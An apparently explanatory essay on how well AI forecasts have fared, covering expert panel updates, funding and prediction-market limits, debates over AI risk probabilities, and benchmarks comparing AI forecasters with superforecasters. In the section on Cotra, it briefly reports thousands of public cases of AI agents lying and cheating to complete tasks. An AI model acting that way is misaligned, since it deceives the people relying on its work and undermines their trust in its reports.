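By September 2026, the unsigned website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had reached verdicts on five well-known predictions and found only one correct, the gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad. The four misses were the first three in the table and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Todd, by contrast, thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have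 done pretty well.

As with Asimov, Clarke and Kurzweil, the score depends on whether a prediction that comes true late counts as wrong. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was right about where programming was going, though wrong about 2025. Five predictions are also too few to support a percentage, and the website aims to record the loudest ones, which are likely to be the most extreme.

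Some of these statements are hard to get wrong. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026". Someone could say that whether they thought the chance was 5% or 60%. LEAP's experts gave numerical forecasts that turned out to be inaccurate, but most company leaders gave no numbers, so nobody can compare the two groups by Brier score.

### Belief, money and who joins AI companies

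Over the past 18 months, such predictions were closer to the truth than those of most people with no financial interest in AI. Fortune reported in March 2025 that many researchers regarded them as marketing, because they help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Chief executives do have a motive to exaggerate, since it is easier to raise money by telling investors that AGI is two years away than that it is 25 years away, but this doesn't show that their claims are false.

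Many people hold similar views without that motive. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030, and presumably few of them were trying to attract investors. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and kept some of the shortest timelines. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 doesn't fit the marketing explanation well either, since the private version gave a higher estimate of AI's effect on the company's research than the public one. But Anthropic may have had another reason to publish a lower estimate, because a higher one would have brought it closer to its own warning threshold.

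Self-selection probably matters as well. People who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to start or join an AI company than people who expect little from it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers expect very fast progress. If half of those 100 join AI companies, and 5% of the other 900 do, the companies will employ 50 people who expect very fast progress and 45 who don't. More than half of their staff will then expect very fast progress, compared with a tenth of the whole field, even if nobody lied or learned anything new at work.

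How much an outsider should trust AI leaders' predictions depends on which of the three explanations is right. If leaders are exaggerating for money, their statements deserve less trust. If they believe what they say because of what they see inside their companies, their statements contain information that outsiders lack. If they held the same beliefs before they joined, their predictions shouldn't be discounted as insincere, but their work at an AI company adds little support for them.

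Both money and self-selection should make people in industry expect faster progress than academics do, and LEAP offers a partial test of this. Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between the groups were small and rarely statistically significant, which counts against the idea that industry is bullish and academia sceptical. However, only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, and the findings are weak evidence about chief executives, who have more money at stake than their staff and were probably more convinced of fast progress to begin with.

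### Who changed their minds

In spring 2026 LEAP's organisers repeated a question for the first time. Panellists had to spread their probability over a ten-level scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average ratings of people who answered both times:

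| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up more than one level, and 11% moved down more than one. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

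In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't makes the median later, in the late 2050s judging by the experts' other dates. The organisers hadn't asked this question before, so the answers don't show whether the experts had changed their minds.

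A few people have changed their minds much more. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, August 2026), he wrote that AI was now close, and gave its success with open mathematical problems as one reason. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

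Dwarkesh Patel's forecast changed more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November he said he expected it by 2030. He had criticised AI models for a year and a half because they can't learn on the job, and he still thinks today's models are worse than people at almost everything. He says that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

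Patel changed his view of AI research. AI got good at mathematics quickly because a computer can check the answers, and he came to think that much of AI research is similar. For instance, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. AI that is good only at such research could then build AI that is good at everything else. Cindy Wu objected on X that defining measures nobody can game is most of the work, and that Patel had skipped it. He replied that advances such as the transformer, which its inventors designed for translation, also helped with many other tasks. That is true of the successful advances, but it doesn't show that AI could identify them beforehand.

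### Stubbornness or caution

The experts' average rose by only 0.20 on a ten-level scale after a year in which AI beat most forecasts, but the size of a change on this scale is a poor measure of how much weight people gave to the evidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI can end up only at level 7 or level 10. The experts' first average of 7.86 then means a 29% chance of level 10, and their second means 35%. That change implies they treated nine months of news as about 1.4 times likelier if AI was heading for level 10 than if it was heading for level 7. The superforecasters went from 17% to 30%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which is roughly the ratio for the Olympiad medal in the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The public went from 6% to 8%, also a ratio of about 1.4. On this reading, the public gave the news as much weight as the experts did and moved less only because they started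 lower, like Ann in the earlier example.

There are decent reasons for not changing the forecasts further. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, and most of the surprises were in tests and mathematics, while employment and productivity had barely changed. Quick reactions can also be wrong. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that writes about AI, recalls that in 2025 people expected models trained to reason about mathematics and code to become good at practical tasks too. By the end of that year, the models still couldn't reliably book a flight. Kokotajlo's median went back and forth in 2025 and 2026, and someone who made half of each change would have swung less.

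The panel's short-term forecasts are harder to defend. The institute had already found that forecasters in its 2022 tournament underestimated AI. After the survey of late 2025, it reported the same about LEAP's forecasts of programming scores. A few months later the panel forecast METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, and one model nearly matched the forecast within three weeks. Any single miss could be bad luck, but a forecaster who notices repeated misses in the same direction, the pattern Barnett asked Erdil about, should correct for them in advance.

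The experts seem to have updated their forecasts of test scores too slowly, but they may have been right to be cautious about changes in society. Patel's reversal doesn't prove them wrong, because it depends on an untested argument about AI research. The panel also answered in spring, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. If the experts' average rises every time the organisers repeat the question, it will start to look as though they habitually update too little, but if it sometimes falls, they were probably weighing the evidence properly.

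## Who pays for long-range forecasting, and what AI forecasters change

It costs money to ask a panel the same questions every year, or to spend months building a model like Cotra's or the AI Futures Project's. People who do this work often say there is too little of it, but that is hard to check because nobody seems to have published a figure for total worldwide spending on careful long-range forecasting.

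### Known spending

One of the few funding figures with a date is for the Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs LEAP. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the institute totaling $6,305,675 over three years, an amount it updated in June 2023. That is about $2.1 million a year, which OpenAI takes in about every 22 minutes at its current revenue. The grants also paid for a new forecasting platform and tests of forecasting techniques, so only part of the money can have gone into long-range forecasts.

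Governments and AI companies pay for some forecasting too, but there seem to be no public totals for either. The research that identified the first superforecasters began in 2010 as an effort to improve US intelligence reports. Google DeepMind once used superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) cites this as an example of how rarely institutions use them. He also writes that prediction markets, where people bet on events, became a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026. Most of that money probably goes on events only weeks or months away, for reasons explained below.

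Some people think forecasting already gets too much funding. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) estimates that the field receives tens of millions of dollars a year and has taken thousands of person-years of work so far. It accepts that the early grants may have been reasonable gambles, but argues that funders who gamble on a few big successes have to stop when those successes don't come. In *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"*, the institute's chief executive, who disclosed an obvious interest in the answer, agreed that people should question the value of this funding.

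Both complaints could be right, since forecasters spend most of their effort on questions that resolve within a few years. But a small budget doesn't prove that long-range work deserves more, because a forecast is useful only if it changes what somebody does. The case for more long-range forecasting is strongest where someone is waiting to use the answer. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere complains that questions about AI rarely bear on a decision. In one tournament, forecasters had to predict how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030. He would rather ask whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or whether a funder will renew a grant.

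### Why few people look far ahead

Nobody may be willing to pay for a useful forecast, because its benefits are spread across many organisations. Suppose a study of when AI will automate research would cost $1 million and save each of 1,000 organisations $10,000. The study would be worth $10 million, but no organisation would gain enough to pay for it alone, and each would prefer to read a study that someone else had bought. A buyer could keep the results secret, but then the other 999 organisations would not benefit.

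Competition makes this worse. An AI company that delays a model for a month to study its effects loses a month to its rivals, who can read whatever it publishes. Sempere says even well-funded forecasting platforms pay forecasters badly, so most are hobbyists who drop out as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable. People who understand AI well can usually earn much more by building it.

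Long-range forecasters also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. Someone who starts making 20-year forecasts at 30 will see the first results at 50. Forecasters can even learn the wrong habits from short-range results. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is 67%, so a forecaster who always says 0% will probably have a better record by then than one who correctly says 2%.

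Writing the questions also takes a lot of time. The organisers of the 2022 tournament spent about six months on operationalisation, which means turning vague claims into questions with checkable answers. Sempere reports that a colleague knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Even the price of computing is hard to define. If a chip maker invests $1 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's own chips, it is unclear what the AI company paid for them. Automation is even harder to define, because new technology often replaces a job without performing the same tasks. Portable music players, for example, gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls.

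One solution is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has done. The result then depends less on any one definition, but this approach requires writing more questions, and forecasters find it dull to answer several that are nearly the same.

### What a bet on 2046 is worth today

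A prediction market pays for forecasting by letting people who know better than the market profit from correcting its price, but this works badly for distant events. Suppose a contract will pay $1 in 20 years if some event has happened by then, and Ann thinks the event is 60% likely, so she expects to receive 60 cents on average. At 5% annual interest, a dollar in 20 years is worth only 1/1.05^20, or about 38 cents, today. The contract is therefore worth 0.6 × 38, or about 23 cents, to her. If the market price is 50 cents, she won't buy, even though she thinks the event is more likely than that price implies.

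She won't bet against the event either. A contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen is worth 0.4 × 38, or about 15 cents, to her, and would cost 50. The next table shows the prices at which she would trade:

| Years until payment | Value today of a certain $1 | Ann bets on the event if the price is below | Ann bets against it if the price is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 cents | 57 cents | 62 cents |
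| 5 | 78 cents | 47 cents | 69 cents |
| 10 | 61 cents | 37 cents | 75 cents |
| 20 | 38 cents | 23 cents | 85 cents |

Ann will correct any price more than a few cents from her own estimate if the event is a year away. If it is 20 years away, she will ignore every price between 23 and 85 cents, so an onlooker who sees a price of 50 cents learns almost nothing about what people like her believe.

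The market could address this by investing traders' money and paying them the interest, but Ann would still gain little by trading. At 5% interest, the contract would pay $2.65 instead of $1, making it worth 60 cents to her today. If she bought it for 50 cents, she would earn, on average, only about 0.9% a year more than by leaving the money in the bank, and she would have a 40% chance of losing all of it. If she could earn 8% a year elsewhere, the contract would be worth only 34 cents to her. She would also have to trust the market to stay open for 20 years.

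Lending Ann the money doesn't help if the lender wants interest too. A loan of 50 cents at 5% grows to $1.33 in 20 years, which is more than the contract can pay. A sponsor could subsidise the loan, but then the sponsor is again paying for a forecast that everybody can use.

Another remedy is a contract that pays out based on what the market, or some other group, predicts a year from now. Ann would get her money back quickly, but she would be betting on other people's opinions. Sempere notes that chaining forecasts like this adds work and takes the question further from the event. Like reciprocal scoring, such a contract pays people for predicting each other, even if they are all wrong about the event.

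None of these remedies solves a problem specific to transformative AI, which is that its arrival may make money worth much less to people, because they would be either dead or already very rich. Suppose the market does pay interest, and everyone thinks transformative AI is 60% likely but values a dollar only a tenth as much if it comes. They will buy a contract that pays $1 if it comes only at prices below about 13 cents. An onlooker would wrongly infer from that price that traders think transformative AI is only 13% likely.

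### Arrhenius and the slowness of science

Scientists could make long-range forecasts without expecting to profit from them, but their profession discourages speculation. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares scientific norms to the rules of evidence in court. A juror might reasonably learn something from rumours about where a defendant was, but courts exclude rumours because admitting them would lead to worse decisions overall. Scientific norms likewise exclude arguments that could be right but that nobody can yet establish, so science reaches the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would.

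Her example is the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who in 1896 made the first estimate of how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. Something like a scientific consensus took about another 80 years to form. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came 94 years after his estimate.

Cotra mostly defends these norms. She argues that people will never agree on priors, so it helps to have a process that identifies evidence strong enough to overwhelm their priors, like the fourth or fifth result that brought Ann and Bob into agreement. Rules such as peer review also work without anyone having to judge whether a particular scientist is honest. She suspects that if governments relied less on established science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

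She nevertheless thinks the same caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed" with AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. But she doesn't think researchers are bound to be too late. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and both have since happened. Researchers have also seen thousands of public examples of agents lying and cheating to complete a task. Because rapid progress produces evidence quickly, agreement may be easier to reach than it was on tobacco or climate change.

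Arrhenius is a favourable example because we know he was on the right track. In 1896 few people could have told his estimate apart from speculation that turned out to be wrong, and the norms that held back his idea also held back bad ones. His case also shows that a good early forecast may achieve little if nobody has a reason to act on it.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Cotra wrote partly in sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with her about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If it bans the open release of AI models because it puts the chance of extinction at 10%, it should be able to explain where the 10% came from.

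An estimate of the risk of extinction by AI could come from past cases, a theory or personal judgement. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates small impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Only personal judgement remains, and in the 2022 tournament the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

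Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's record can justify such a judgement. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the other had the better Brier score. The scores are so close because the 1% minimum changes only one forecast in a hundred, by less than a percentage point.

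The trillion partly reflects the set-up. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance was one in a million. Almost certainly none would happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%, so the exaggeration would show. But nobody can be scored on 300 kinds of human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for extinction risk.

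They do accept forecasts of milestones, such as economic effects and benchmark scores, because forecasters can build a track record on those. They want governments to adopt policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

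Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against treating a 3% or 10% estimate of AI risk as a measurement. They are less convincing about what to do instead, because a government that leaves AI alone is also acting on a guess about the risk. They answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof, but that is a view about values, which better forecasts won't settle.

### Separating ignorance from chance

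Another response is to keep using numbers but give more than one. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by CSET, Lohn (2026) asks readers to imagine a six-sided die and suppose they have seen three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank, so a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one side in six definitely has a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility. The gap between them is the share of sides that haven't been seen.

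Experts on AI could likewise divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of a catastrophe by dividing the evidence for it by the total evidence for and against. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% gives a probability of 25% and claims to know everything relevant. Another who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% gives the same probability but is saying that almost nothing is known. A policymaker who heard only "25%" from both would miss the difference.

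Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose probabilities of catastrophe he gives as 0.1% and 25%. In principle, both groups could see the same evidence for a catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics saw 49.95% against it and the concerned group saw only 0.15%. Their dispute would then be about the evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the participants how much evidence they saw on each side, so this is only a possibility.

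The method has its own difficulties. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn admits that the rules for combining experts can give strange results, and that Belief is another attempt "to quantify the unknowable". When ignorance is 99.6%, the probability also depends on tiny amounts of evidence. Raising the evidence for a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3% doubles the probability from 25% to 50%. Lohn's more modest suggestion, that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side, is easier to accept.

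### ForecastBench

If cost is the main obstacle to long-range forecasting, AI may remove it. Alexander paid $8 for an AI system to estimate the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes it gave an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander thinks a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. The institute's $6.3 million grant would buy nearly 800,000 forecasts at $8 each.

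The agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know until 2040 whether the answers were accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench to compare AI with people on questions that resolve sooner. Each round has 500 questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have read the answers during training. Half are market questions, which the institute takes from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and temperatures.

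Forecasters answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for how hard the questions were. It then converts the score to an index:

*Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)*

A perfect forecaster scores 100. Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50.

AI models have improved steadily at forecasting. A model from October 2024 had a Brier score of 0.117 and the best one a year later had 0.102, still 0.017 behind the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026 it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question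 into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that on market questions in April, the superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 and the best AI 0.059. By August the index figures implied about 0.060 for the superforecasters and 0.055 for Cassi. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts. Their score changed because the published score includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen, as Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line*. Scores from the same day can therefore be compared with each other, but not with scores from other months.

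### Good Judgment's objections

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI models forecast as well as superforecasters. It points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. They have also answered none of the questions that the newest models answered. The company thinks many of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July so far, are too easy to settle from records.

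Many superforecasters share these doubts. The median superforecaster on LEAP expected AI to win on ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than the median expert's 2030. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes several who thought a win would mean little. One noted that with new systems entering every two weeks, some system would eventually succeed by luck.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how AI compares with human forecasters, but Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, invites AI companies to hold a contest on shared questions, which would clearly be a better test. Metaculus already has its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. In the middle of 2025 the professionals won by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 they beat a team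 of the ten best systems by only 0.26 points, far too little to distinguish from luck. Hatch replies that Metaculus's professionals are not certified superforecasters, but that seems a smaller weakness than comparing people and AI on different questions.

Good Judgment's most important objection is that forecasters on ForecastBench can copy the market price, which they can see for each market question. One older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus tested 527 entries and found 442 significantly less accurate than the price they had seen. After correcting for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. The institute's own baseline models had a median index of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than that from always answering 50%. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

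The superforecasters saw the prices too, so neither side had an unfair advantage. Reliance on prices matters more in long-range forecasting, where an AI will often find no price to start from, or one that interest rates have distorted. The newest systems may do much better without a price than those baseline models did, but the main leaderboard doesn't show it.

### Whether AI can find the cruxes

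AI forecasters would be more useful in this field if they could identify the cruxes of a dispute beforehand, because people could then look for the evidence that matters. Probabilities alone wouldn't settle these disputes. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether a model could do this on 59 American college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions. They asked the model which factual questions its forecasts would disagree about. Separately, they collected many forecasts of the same event and compared them in pairs to find the questions on which the forecasts actually differed.

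For one game, the model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about whether free throws would be decisive. One actual point of disagreement was how often a team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier match. To compare the predicted and actual disagreements, Reber and colleagues pooled the two lists, grouped questions that meant the same thing and counted the groups with questions from both. In basketball, 13% of the groups had questions from both lists, compared with 39% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. On the Metaculus questions, the figures were 40% and 71%, so the model was worse than chance at naming its own cruxes in both cases. Reading a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many.

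Reber and colleagues used small models, and on the Metaculus questions the model had not seen the news that the forecasts relied on. They also weighted trivial and important cruxes equally. Stronger models may do better, and a crux between two runs of one model is not the same as a crux between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Still, the remedy they found is inexpensive. To learn what a forecast depends on, someone can run it many times and compare the results, which would be prohibitively expensive with people.

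### From one year to twenty

AI could now produce long-range forecasts in almost any quantity, but the evidence that it forecasts well comes from questions that resolve soon. Some ForecastBench questions look up to ten years ahead, but most of the questions resolved so far had the shortest horizons. Accuracy over one year is a poor guide to accuracy over 20. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year and a forecaster thinks the chance is 4%. On a one-year question, the error adds only 0.0004 to her expected Brier score, too little to notice. On a 20-year question, she would give the event a 56% chance when the true figure is 33%.

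Good short-range forecasters may also have learned habits that don't suit long-range questions. Sempere suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for next year but may be a bad one for the next few decades. An AI trained to do well on questions that resolve soon could learn the same rule, and thousands of copies of it would all make the same mistake. AI forecasts may also do little to persuade people. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking two AI systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and remained hopeful, partly because AI experts have often predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have.

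De Neufville thinks the greater benefit may come from asking AI many related questions, so that decision-makers can see what would make an outcome more or less likely. A government could compare a hundred policies in an afternoon, which it could never afford to do with human forecasters. But somebody still has to write clear questions, and Good Judgment found that questions written by AI models relied on data that nobody collects and left it unclear what would count as a yes.

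AI might also help with the lack of feedback. Forecasters can already practise on past events whose outcomes they don't know, though Sempere calls this an imperfect shortcut. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 2000, ask it thousands of questions about the next 20 years and score its answers immediately. No human forecaster has been able to test that many 20-year forecasts without waiting 20 years. For the test to work, researchers would have to keep every later document out of the training data, since a single one could give away an answer, and avoid choosing questions that seem important only in hindsight.
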